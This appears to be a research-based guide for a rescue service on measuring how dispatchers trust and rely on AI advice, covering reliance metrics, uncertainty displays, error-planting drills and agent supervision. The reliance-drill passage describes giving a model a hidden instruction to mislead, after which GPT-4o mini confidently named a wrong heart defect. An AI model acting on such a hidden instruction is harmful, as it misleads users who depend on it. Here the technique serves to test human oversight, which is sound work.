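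Once an update has passed these tests, the service can learn more by introducing it on a random half of shifts. Everyone would still have a model to work with, so the refusals METR encountered shouldn't arise. Three months of this would give about 250 incidents for each version. If roughly 69% of searches succeed, the standard error of the difference would be about four percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious decline before the old version is gone.

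## How is trust calibration measured?

A dispatcher can trust a model the right amount on average and still trust it at the wrong times. In *Trust in automation*, a review that much later research builds on, Lee and See (2004) distinguish calibration from resolution. Calibration, in their narrower sense, is how well a person's trust matches the machine's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short distrust. Resolution is how precisely trust changes with differences in capability.

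Suppose half of the rescue service's calls come at night. The model picks the better of two search areas 90% of the time by day but only 50% at night, so its overall success rate is 70%. A tester asks the dispatcher how many of the model's next ten answers will be right, and she says 7.5 by day and 6.5 at night. Her average estimate of 7 matches the model's overall success rate, so her trust is well calibrated overall. But her resolution is poor, because the model's success rate falls by 40 percentage points at night and her estimate falls by only 10. She will probably follow the model too often at night and too rarely by day.

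Lee and See also describe specificity, the degree to which trust applies to a particular part or function of a machine. A dispatcher might reasonably trust the model to read a map but not to estimate how fast an injured man walks.

Both overtrust and distrust have had serious consequences. In Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, while some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

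Trust also affects behaviour only indirectly. Lee and See place it in a sequence where beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A dispatcher may trust the model and intend to use it but have no time to type the notes. Testers therefore can't infer trust from behaviour alone, or behaviour from trust.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

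Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the best-known trust questionnaires in 2000. People rate its 12 statements, some expressing trust and others suspicion, from 1 to 7. Wojton and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses later developed a shorter questionnaire for defence testing, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Its nine statements cover how well people think they understand the system and how well they think it performs. The separate scores are useful because a dispatcher who rates the model's performance highly but her own understanding poorly may need training.

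Researchers often check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. A high alpha shows that the statements measure something consistently, but it doesn't show that they measure trust or that the trust is deserved.

Trust scales and performance measures also use different units. An average trust rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with a success rate of 70%, so a standard scale can show that trust rose after an update but not whether it is now too high. Asking people how many of the next ten answers will be right avoids this problem, because their estimate can be compared directly with the result. However, this measures only expected performance, which is one part of trust.

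Behaviour is closer to what matters to a service, since a wrong plan does no harm until someone acts on it. But a log of which answers people accept, change or reject doesn't show why. A dispatcher may accept a plan because she trusts it, because her supervisor expects her to, or because she would have chosen the same area anyway.

Some researchers record heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity or eye movements. These recordings don't interrupt the work and can track changes from moment to moment. But a dispatcher's pulse may rise because she doubts the plan or because five calls are open, and no heart rate corresponds to a particular level of trust. Eye movements are easier to interpret, since they can show whether she looked at the caller's notes before accepting a plan, although not whether she took them in.

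| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | People's attitude, even when they had no chance to act on it | Whether they follow good advice and reject bad advice |
| Log of behaviour | What people accepted, changed or rejected | Why they did it, or what they would have done without the advice |
| Bodily signals | Changes in effort, arousal or attention during the work | Whether trust caused the change |

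### Answer, advice, answer again

Testers can find out what a person would have done without the advice by asking her before she sees it. In the judge-advisor design, which comes from research on advice between people, the "judge" answers a question, sees the advisor's answer, and then answers again. The dispatcher might choose the creek, see that the model recommends the ridge, and decide whether to switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 used a design like this, with two or more steps.

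For numerical answers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the dispatcher first estimates that the hiker is 2 km from the car park, the model's estimate is 6 km, and she settles on 5 km. The weight is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

The formula fails when the advice equals the first answer, because it divides by zero, and it gives erratic results when the two are close. If the dispatcher had started at 5.8 km and still ended at 5 km, the weight would be −4. More importantly, the formula measures how much the advice influenced her, not how much it should have. If the hiker was 3 km away, a weight of 0.25 would have given the correct distance.

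The two-step design also changes the task. Writing down a first answer may make people think harder than usual or make them reluctant to change their minds. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which some participants predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested before seeing the AI's prediction, while others saw it from the start. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups. This is reassuring, but it is only one experiment, on a task unlike dispatching. To check for such effects, a tester could show a random half of the crews the advice immediately and compare the two halves' final scores.

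### Two dispatchers who follow the model equally often

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses people's first answers to calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong.

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where only the AI was right at first

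relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where only the person was right at first

Suppose two dispatchers each make the same 100 decisions between two options, such as creek or ridge. Before seeing the model's advice, both are right on the same 60 decisions. The model is right on 70. Each dispatcher keeps her answer when it matches the model's advice.

| Before the dispatcher sees the advice | Decisions | First dispatcher right at the end | Second dispatcher right at the end |
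|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 30 | 21 | 28 |
| Only the dispatcher right | 20 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 69 | 83 |

The first dispatcher's relative AI reliance is 21/30 = 0.70 and her relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40. Her total of 69 is one less than the model scored alone, so synergy is −1, as it was in the three-arm study. The second dispatcher's rates are 0.93 and 0.75, and synergy is +13.

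Two people each switch to the model's answer in 33 of 50 disagreements. The first switches in 21 cases where the model is right and 12 where it is wrong, and the second switches in 28 where it is right and 5 where it is wrong. A tester who counted only how often they followed the model would see no difference between them, and might even call both well calibrated because the 66% rate at which they follow the model is close to the 60% rate at which it is right.

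Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used Schemmer and colleagues' method. Another ten used an older method, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of right advice as under-reliance. By that count, the first dispatcher over-relies in 22 of the 30 cases where the model is wrong, and the second in 15. The older method does distinguish the two dispatchers, but each total includes the ten cases where the dispatcher had already chosen the same wrong option, so the model didn't cause those mistakes.

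The other two studies used an approach by Cabitza and colleagues that measures whether the technology's influence was beneficial or detrimental, including in cases where the person and the AI agreed. It uses odds ratios instead of proportions, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases of agreement because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. But testers should still report the number of these cases, since a model that confirms a wrong answer may stop someone from checking it again.

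A perfect score of 1 on both rates is often impossible, and a low rate can be a sensible response to errors that nobody could spot. Schemmer and colleagues point out that some AI errors follow a pattern that people can learn, while others are random. If nothing in a call reveals when the model is wrong, the best policy is to follow whichever partner is better on average. The first dispatcher would then score 70 by always following the model, up from 69, although her relative self-reliance would fall from 0.40 to zero.

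The rates are also less precise than a test of 100 decisions might suggest. The first dispatcher's relative self-reliance is based on only 20 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. With a better model, there might be only four such cases in every 100 decisions, so collecting 20 would take 500 decisions. Testers can instead include more cases where the model is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues showed participants wrong advice half the time, from a model that was normally 86% accurate. But the team's overall score in such a test doesn't apply to ordinary work.

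### Separating skill from willingness to switch

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of skill. Here the "signal" is correct advice during a disagreement. The hit rate is how often the dispatcher switches when the model is right, and the false-alarm rate is how often she switches when it is wrong. Sensitivity, usually written d′, is

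d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who switches as often when the advice is wrong as when it is right has a sensitivity of zero.

First dispatcher: z(21/30) − z(12/20) = 0.27

Second dispatcher: z(28/30) − z(5/20) = 2.18

In the same theory, the criterion measures a person's general willingness to switch. It is minus the average of the two z values, and a negative criterion means the person leans towards the model. The criterion is −0.39 for the first dispatcher and −0.41 for the second, so they are almost equally willing to switch, although the second is far better at choosing when to do so.

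With this few decisions, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about −0.5 to 1.0 for the first dispatcher and from 1.3 to 3.1 for the second. The testers can conclude that the second dispatcher is better at telling right advice from wrong, but not that the first has any skill at it. The calculation also assumes that each dispatcher's impressions of right and wrong advice follow normal curves with the same spread. Testers can't check this with only one rate of switching to right advice and one rate of switching to wrong advice. If someone never switches to wrong advice, z for that rate is infinite, so testers have to add a small correction.

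### What each kind of mistake costs

Sensitivity doesn't show how many decisions the service gets wrong because people misjudge the advice, or how many more it would get right if they followed the model more or less often. The usual definitions can also lead to contradictory conclusions. The first dispatcher scores below the model alone, which suggests she should follow it more. But she made 12 mistakes by accepting wrong advice and only nine by rejecting right advice, which suggests she should follow it less. Guo and colleagues found the same contradiction in published research. They propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and chooses between them as well as the available information allows.

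Their method uses four scores. The values below assume that the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right.

| Score | Meaning | First dispatcher | Second dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The better of always following the AI and always following the person | 70 | 70 |
| Benchmark | The ideal decision-maker's score | 90 | 90 |
| Benchmark at the same reliance | The ideal decision-maker's score when forced to follow the AI as often as the real person does | 87 | 87 |
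| Actual score | What the person achieves with the AI | 69 | 83 |

The benchmark is 90 because the dispatcher and the model are both wrong in ten cases. An ideal decision-maker reaches it by following the model in 30 of the 50 disagreements. The dispatchers follow it in 33. An ideal decision-maker who followed the model that often would have to accept wrong advice three times and would score 87.

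Guo and colleagues then divide the loss in two:

reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at the same reliance) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (benchmark at the same reliance − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. For both dispatchers it is 3/20 = 0.15. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, and it is 18/20 = 0.90 for the first dispatcher and 4/20 = 0.20 for the second. Both over-rely on the model, but the first is much worse at choosing when to follow it, so she needs to learn when the model is wrong. If a supervisor only told her to trust it less, and she switched three fewer times at random, she would avoid about one mistake and make about two new ones.

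These figures depend on how much the ideal decision-maker could have known. A benchmark of 90 is an upper bound, since even an excellent dispatcher can't always tell who is right. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower bound, by sorting cases into groups and letting the ideal decision-maker use only those groups.

Suppose the 50 disagreements split evenly between day and night, and the model is right in 20 of the 25 by day and in 10 of the 25 at night. The best rule is to follow the model by day and the dispatcher at night, which scores 40 + 20 + 15 = 75. Against this benchmark, the first dispatcher loses 1.6 points through her level of reliance and 4.4 through poor discrimination, instead of 3 and 18. Discrimination is still her main problem, but she has much less to gain from fixing it if the time of day is her only clue. The second dispatcher scores 83, so unless she was lucky, she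 must be using clues other than the time of day.

Applying the method to earlier experiments changed some of their conclusions. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

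In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker who had the AI's answers would have gained little from also seeing theirs. Guo and colleagues consider this design poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. Testers can check for this problem before recruiting anyone for the assisted condition, because the calculation requires only the answers that the people and the AI give separately.

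The framework assumes that people form their own answer, look at the AI's, and choose one of the two, so it does not cover a dispatcher who combines them into a third. It can, however, account for some mistakes being more serious than others. The service could count a decision that sends a crew towards a cliff as ten ordinary mistakes and recalculate every score.

### When both members are calibrated and the team is not

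Software can also merge the person's answer with the model's, or decide which of them should handle a case. Both need a different, statistical kind of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated in this sense if events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. She can be calibrated over all calls but not over night calls, so the result depends on how the cases are grouped.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, examine teams whose members are each calibrated for their own way of grouping cases. They prove that the two merging methods they studied can preserve calibration for the model's groups, but cannot preserve it for the person's groups under fairly general conditions.

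Suppose half of the calls concern terrain where the hiker is by the creek 90% of the time, and half concern terrain where the figure is 60%. The dispatcher can tell the two apart and the model can't, so the model gives the creek a 75% chance every time. The dispatcher reports only "creek" or "ridge", and, as the theory assumes, says "creek" on 90% of calls of the first kind and 60% of the second. When she says "creek", the merging software should raise its estimate to

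(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.78

The 78% figure is correct across all the calls where the dispatcher says "creek", but it is 12 points too low for the first kind of terrain and 18 points too high for the second. She knows more about the terrain than she conveys by saying "creek", and the software can't recover that information.

One of the methods also treats the person's answer as independent evidence, which is wrong when she and the model have the same information. If a perfect model gives the creek an 80% chance, and a dispatcher who is right 70% of the time agrees after reading the same map, the method raises the estimate to about 90%. Her agreement adds no new information, so the correct figure is still 80%.

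Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether better model calibration improves predictions that merge a model's answers with people's, using almost 29,000 classifications of images by 145 people. They adjusted how well calibrated the model was and merged each version's answers with the people's. The best-calibrated version never produced the best merged predictions. In a second test, with skin lesions, a simple statistical model stood in for the person. It saw the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but not the picture. In this test, better calibration of the image model improved the merged predictions. Merging therefore seems to work best when people have information that the model lacks, although the second test only simulated people.

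Delegation assigns each case to either the person or the model, which then makes the prediction alone. Their predictions are never merged, so each member's calibration is preserved. The difficulty is designing a rule that assigns each case to the member who is better at it. Suppose the dispatcher is right 95% of the time in valleys she knows and 55% elsewhere, the calls are split evenly between the two, and the model is right 80% of the time everywhere. If the rule doesn't take into account which valleys she knows, it can use only her average of 75%, so it sends every call to the model and the team is right 80% of the time. Sending her the calls from familiar valleys and the model the rest would raise that to 87.5%.

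More data on the calls won't close that gap if the data never include what the dispatcher knows. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore consider merging the more natural choice when the person has a lot of private information. A third option is to let the dispatcher claim cases herself, but this depends on how well she judges her own knowledge.

The proofs assume that the person and the model are both calibrated to begin with, which is hard to verify. But most of the results describe failures that occur even under this favourable assumption, so the difficulty matters less. The theory also covers only choices from a fixed list and team members who don't adapt to each other. It still gives testers a good reason to check the merged predictions separately for each kind of case that experienced dispatchers distinguish, and to test an assignment rule as its own component.

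### How far questionnaires and behaviour agree

People who say they trust an AI more tend to follow its advice more often, but the relationship is moderate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their trust and willingness to rely on a system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation between people. The ratings correlated at only 0.26 with how often people used the AI's explanations. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the AI.

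Measurement error probably makes the first relationship look weaker than it is, since both the ratings and a short series of decisions are noisy. But even if trust ratings correlated perfectly with following advice, that wouldn't establish calibration. The two dispatchers in the example follow the model equally often and could give it identical trust ratings, yet one of them gets 14 more decisions right.

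A trust questionnaire can miss a change in behaviour. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an older kind of text classifier. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the classifier. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), but average trust was almost the same, at 4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them.

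The researchers also argue that people didn't simply follow the AI more often, because relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them). This is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about five. Self-reliance could therefore have fallen by as much as AI reliance rose.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) warns against a similar mistake. In its experiment, explanations increased overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the experiment found no sign that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. Overall appropriate reliance can rise just because people follow a mostly correct AI more often. If the AI is right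 70% of the time and people become five percentage points more likely to accept any piece of advice, appropriate reliance rises by 3.5 points from right advice and falls by 1.5 from wrong advice, for a net gain of two.

Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Their evidence comes mostly from people with no particular expertise, who took part in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Professional dispatchers may know better when to trust themselves, and their ratings may match their behaviour more closely, but a buyer can't safely assume either without testing.

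### A minimum set of measures

Since the Department of Defense's guidebook sets no scale or threshold for trust, the rescue service has to choose its own measures. The evidence above supports a fairly short list:

- For a sample of decisions, record the dispatcher's first answer, the model's answer, her final answer and the correct one.
- Report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately, with the number of cases behind each, and add the number of cases where both were wrong from the start.
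- Report the scores of the dispatchers alone, the model alone and the two together.
- Calculate sensitivity or discrimination loss, and repeat the main results for conditions in which the model's performance differs, such as day and night.
- Ask dispatchers how many of the model's next ten answers will be right in each condition, and compare this with how many are.
- Give a short established trust questionnaire before and after the test, without changing its wording.

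The questionnaire predicts behaviour poorly, but it is worth keeping because it can reveal a dispatcher who follows the model only on instruction and may stop when nobody is watching. Physiological measures are optional, and eye tracking is probably the most useful.

The service should also decide before the test how low either rate may fall, and set a stricter limit where a mistake could endanger a crew. If it can do only one item on the list, it should record the four answers. All the reliance rates and scores can be calculated from that record later, but a first answer can't be added if the dispatcher never gave one.

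## How must trust measures change when the AI writes long answers and acts over time?

When a dispatcher chooses between searching the creek and the ridge, testers can record four clear answers: her first answer, the model's answer, her final answer and the correct one. When the model writes a full search plan, testers may have none of these. The dispatcher rarely writes her own plan first, because the model is there to save her that work. The model's plan may be only partly right, with the correct starting point but the wrong trail name. The plan also depends on the notes she typed, so if it doesn't mention an injury, she may have left it out of her notes. She seldom accepts or rejects the whole plan, and usually edits it before sending it, for example by cutting a paragraph or moving a crew.

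*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians nearly always edited the drafts they used, so a log with only "accepted" and "rejected" would miss most of what they did. Researchers often measure edit distance instead, which is the number of small changes needed to turn the draft into the final text. This is easy to calculate but can mislead, because a small edit such as adding "not" can reverse an instruction, and rewording every sentence to be more polite can leave the facts unchanged.

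### Counting claims

Testers can instead split a draft into atomic claims, which each make one point and can be verified separately. In an example from *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a single sentence makes at least three claims when it advises people to call their provider because a charge may be reversible and other users report success.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model splits sentences, replaces pronouns with names, restores missing times and causes, adds context, and checks that each claim is concrete enough to verify. For example, "He went up there before dark" might become "The hiker started up the ridge trail before 18:00."

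Someone then labels each claim. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "not verifiable". A search plan needs the third because nobody yet knows where the hiker is. Software can suggest labels, but people should confirm them. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* cites a balanced accuracy of 77.4% for the automatic checker MiniCheck on a standard benchmark. In a draft with 16 correct claims and 4 incorrect ones, a checker that is right 77.4% of the time on both kinds would flag about three of the incorrect claims and nearly four of the correct ones.

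Suppose a dispatcher reads that draft, checks 8 of its 20 claims and finds 3 of the 4 errors. Checking 8 claims at random would find 8 × 4/20 = 1.6 errors on average. She found nearly twice as many, so she may know where to look. But random checking would find three or more errors about 15% of the time, so one draft is weak evidence. If she found 12 of the 16 errors across four such drafts, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because random checking would find at least that many only about 0.2% of the time.

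The dispatcher may have missed the error because she never checked that claim, or because she checked it and wrongly decided it was correct. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, successfully or not) and reliance. All 18 studies in its review table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two scepticism. A log of which notes, maps and links the dispatcher opened, with her verdict on each claim, would usually show which step failed.

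A count of claims needs three additions:

- **Importance.** A wrong cliff edge matters more than a misspelt crew name, so testers should report dangerous errors separately. If one wrong car park makes six later claims wrong, they should count one mistake with six consequences.
- **Omissions.** No list of the draft's claims can include the injury that the draft left out, so testers still need to trace the important facts from the caller's script.
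- **Origin.** The log should keep the notes and every version of the plan, so that testers can see whether an error began in the dispatcher's notes, the model's draft or her edits.

### Planting errors

To measure how many errors a reader finds, testers must know where the errors are. They can check every claim themselves, which is slow, or plant the errors. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting them in the workplace. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly adds mistakes to an AI's output and checks whether the user notices. The closest existing practice is sending fake scam emails to test a company's staff.

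Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better alone. A planted error therefore tests over-reliance only if the dispatcher could have avoided it without the model. The investigator can edit the output by hand or give the model a hidden instruction to mislead. Given such an instruction, GPT-4o mini confidently named the wrong heart defect in an exam question it usually answered correctly. Editing by hand is slower but gives the investigator more control, since a model told to mislead may add mistakes that nobody recorded.

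Planted errors can greatly reduce users' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. According to the review, the first 10 suggestions were all right and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and generated no text, and a perfect start followed by errors in 30% of cases is unlike most real use. The experiment shows that experts can follow bad advice, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in normal work.

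Planting errors at a realistic rate makes a drill slow. If the model writes 150 plans a month and testers plant an error in 1 of every 50, they plant three a month and need almost seven months to reach 20. A higher rate is faster, but dispatchers learn to expect errors. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so reusing the model's own past mistakes makes sense.

Planted errors also help testers estimate how many natural errors people miss, if both kinds are equally hard to spot. Suppose a dispatcher finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 6 natural ones. She caught 75% of the planted errors, so there were probably about 8 natural errors, of which she missed about 2.

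The main ethical problem is that a dispatcher who fails a drill during a real search may send a crew to the wrong ridge. Hunter and colleagues base the choice between realism and safety on how confident the investigator is of stopping the drill before it causes serious harm. They advise less confidence where people work under time pressure or make irreversible decisions, and would never run a drill in live nuclear command. By that reasoning, search and rescue drills should use simulated calls, which a supervisor can stop when a real call arrives.

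Drills can harm staff as well. People may feel anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good advice, or switch to an AI tool that nobody monitors. Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing everyone and starting with a simple warning for those who fail. Telling staff that drills take place, but not when, would keep some of the surprise without hiding the practice from them.

### What readers infer from the wording

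A dispatcher with no time to check all 20 claims may check only the ones that sound doubtful. This works only if the wording reflects how likely the model is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 people and three models from before 2025 in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025).

The researchers estimated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its answers, which users don't normally see. Participants saw only the question and the model's written answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. To measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, the researchers took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculated the share of pairs in which the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect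 separation gives 1.

The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about their errors, but little of it reached readers.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers selected questions across the whole range of model confidence. The models therefore got only 50% to 63% of them right, and people used to better results may have expected too much. But high expectations alone wouldn't stop someone from rating the right answers above the wrong ones.

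Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling which were right. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Across the three models, people scored 0.54 at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw long explanations, and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". A rescue service could test for the same effect by giving dispatchers long and short versions of a plan with identical claims and comparing how many claims they check in each.

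Steyvers and colleagues also looked at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer the model gave a low probability. In those cases people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because few knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

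### How finely to show uncertainty

A plan could show one confidence score, or mark each doubtful step or word. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested these options on 192 people in the US, none of whom had medical jobs. Each person answered eight hard medical questions using prewritten answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. The participants were split into four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on doubtful words. Participants could open the answer's links or search the web before deciding.

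| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Final answers correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Marking words raised people's agreement with the AI by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

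Marking steps reduced checking. The share of questions on which people searched the web fell from 34.2% to 24.7%, and the share on which they opened a link fell from 55.7% to 31.8%. (The size of the second fall is uncertain, because the paper also gives separate rates for right and wrong answers, and neither is above 20.4%, so they can't average 31.8%.) Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the display as a substitute for checking elsewhere. But people who saw the marked steps searched on 33.9% of questions when the AI was wrong and only 15.7% when it was right, so their checks were fairly well aimed, which a simple count of checks would not show.

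The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail because the scores also differed in how they were calculated and whether people saw them as a bar, a diagram or coloured text. The scores could also be overconfident, as they often are in real products. A buyer can't assume that the same display would have the same effect in a control room. When testing one, the buyer should log when users check the AI's answers as well as when they agree with them.

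Showing evidence beside each claim can also affect how much people trust a model without clearly affecting how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that does this for questions about research papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model with this interface than with the ordinary one. Their reliance didn't change significantly, but such a small study could have missed a modest change.

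Blanchard and colleagues found the weakest evidence for general warnings that AI can make mistakes. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. For example, a dispatcher can learn what to check from "This model often confuses the two creek trails," but not from "check important information."

### Timing the decision

*Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) proposes measuring Trust Calibration Time, the time and effort a developer needs to reach an informed judgement about an AI's suggestion. Timing starts when the suggestion and its explanation appear and stops when the developer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. Testers can also time each activity separately, such as reading the explanation, running tests and comparing alternatives.

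An expert may quickly see that a routine plan is sound, but a tired colleague may approve it just as quickly without reading it. A long review can mean careful checking or a badly written plan. Melo therefore wants testers to interpret review time alongside the quality of the decision, not simply to minimise it.

Even when testers record quality, an average time can mislead. One dispatcher might spend 40 seconds on every plan, and another 20 seconds on each of four routine plans and two minutes on a risky one. Both average 40 seconds, but only the second adjusts her effort to the risk. Testers should compare times for easy and hard plans, and for right and wrong ones, and should subtract time spent on other calls.

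Melo presents the measure as a proposal to test, and the values in its worked example are made up. The measure's name is also misleading, because timing stops when the developer decides, whether or not the judgement was informed.

### Trust after errors and updates

Most of these studies measure trust in a single session. *Authorship Drift* (2026) tracks people's trust in a language model, and their belief in their own ability, while they write an essay with it. It follows changes within each person because people interpret rating scales differently. Two dispatchers who trust an AI equally may rate their trust 5 and 6 out of 7, but a fall from 6 to 3 by the same dispatcher is easier to interpret.

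A study based on an essay covers much less time than months of shifts. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a one-time survey, calls for longitudinal studies of repeated use and software updates. It also found that some people who said they checked everything had accepted AI summaries uncritically. Studies that follow the same users for many weeks seem to be rare, so a rescue service would have to collect much of this evidence itself.

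An evaluation could ask users every week how many of the model's next ten answers they expect to be right, to see whether their trust changes by a reasonable amount after an error. Suppose a dispatcher has seen 70 of 100 plans succeed. One more failure makes that 70 of 101, or 69%, so her estimate should hardly change. If it falls from seven in ten to three in ten, she has probably overreacted, unless the failure revealed a fault that will recur.

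The old record is weaker evidence after an update. Suppose she now counts those 100 plans as only ten, seven of them successes. If three of the next four plans fail, her estimate should drop from 70% to 57%, or 8 of 14. Testers can measure how many weeks people's estimates take to match the new version's success rate. If dispatchers don't know about the update, they have no reason to discount the old record, and the delay is partly the service's fault.

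Trust can also recover when the model hasn't improved. A fluent apology may reassure a dispatcher even though the model will make the same mistake again. To test this, the service could plant an error in simulated sessions, then give half the crews an apology and the other half an accurate description of the fault, and compare how often each group catches the next similar error.

### Handing over a whole task

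Suppose the model can also message crews, book a helicopter and update the map. The dispatcher then judges a sequence of actions, some of which she can't undo. If each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds 82% of the time. A log of only her final approval wouldn't show where she could have stopped a mistake.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviewed 24 publications and found no validated test of a person's ability to make all the decisions needed to supervise such agents, though some tests cover parts of that ability. The table adapts several of these decisions to the control room.

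| Decision | What testers could record |
|---|---|
| How much access to give the agent | Permissions that the task didn't need |
| Whether to approve its plan | What the dispatcher checked before the first irreversible action |
| Whether new information makes the plan obsolete | Time from the new call to stopping or changing the task |
| Whether to continue, go back, restart or ask for help | Whether the mistake reached a crew |
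| Whether the task is finished | Whether she confirmed it with the crew or accepted the agent's report |

Asking dispatchers how well they supervise agents is unlikely to help. Verí combined three comparisons of self-rated and tested knowledge of AI and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three came from one research programme and none tested supervision of agents, but they don't support using self-ratings in place of a practical test.

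Testers must also establish whether the dispatcher had real control. Melo warns that human review can become nominal when the checkpoint is too rushed. If the agent sends a crew after ten seconds and checking the plan takes a minute, testers can learn little about her trust from her failure to object. A second agent as reviewer may not help if it uses the same model as the first and misses the same errors.

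### When several people share the model

A team average can hide opposite errors. Suppose seven of the model's next ten plans will succeed. One dispatcher expects ten successes and the other expects four, so their average estimate is right although each is off by three.

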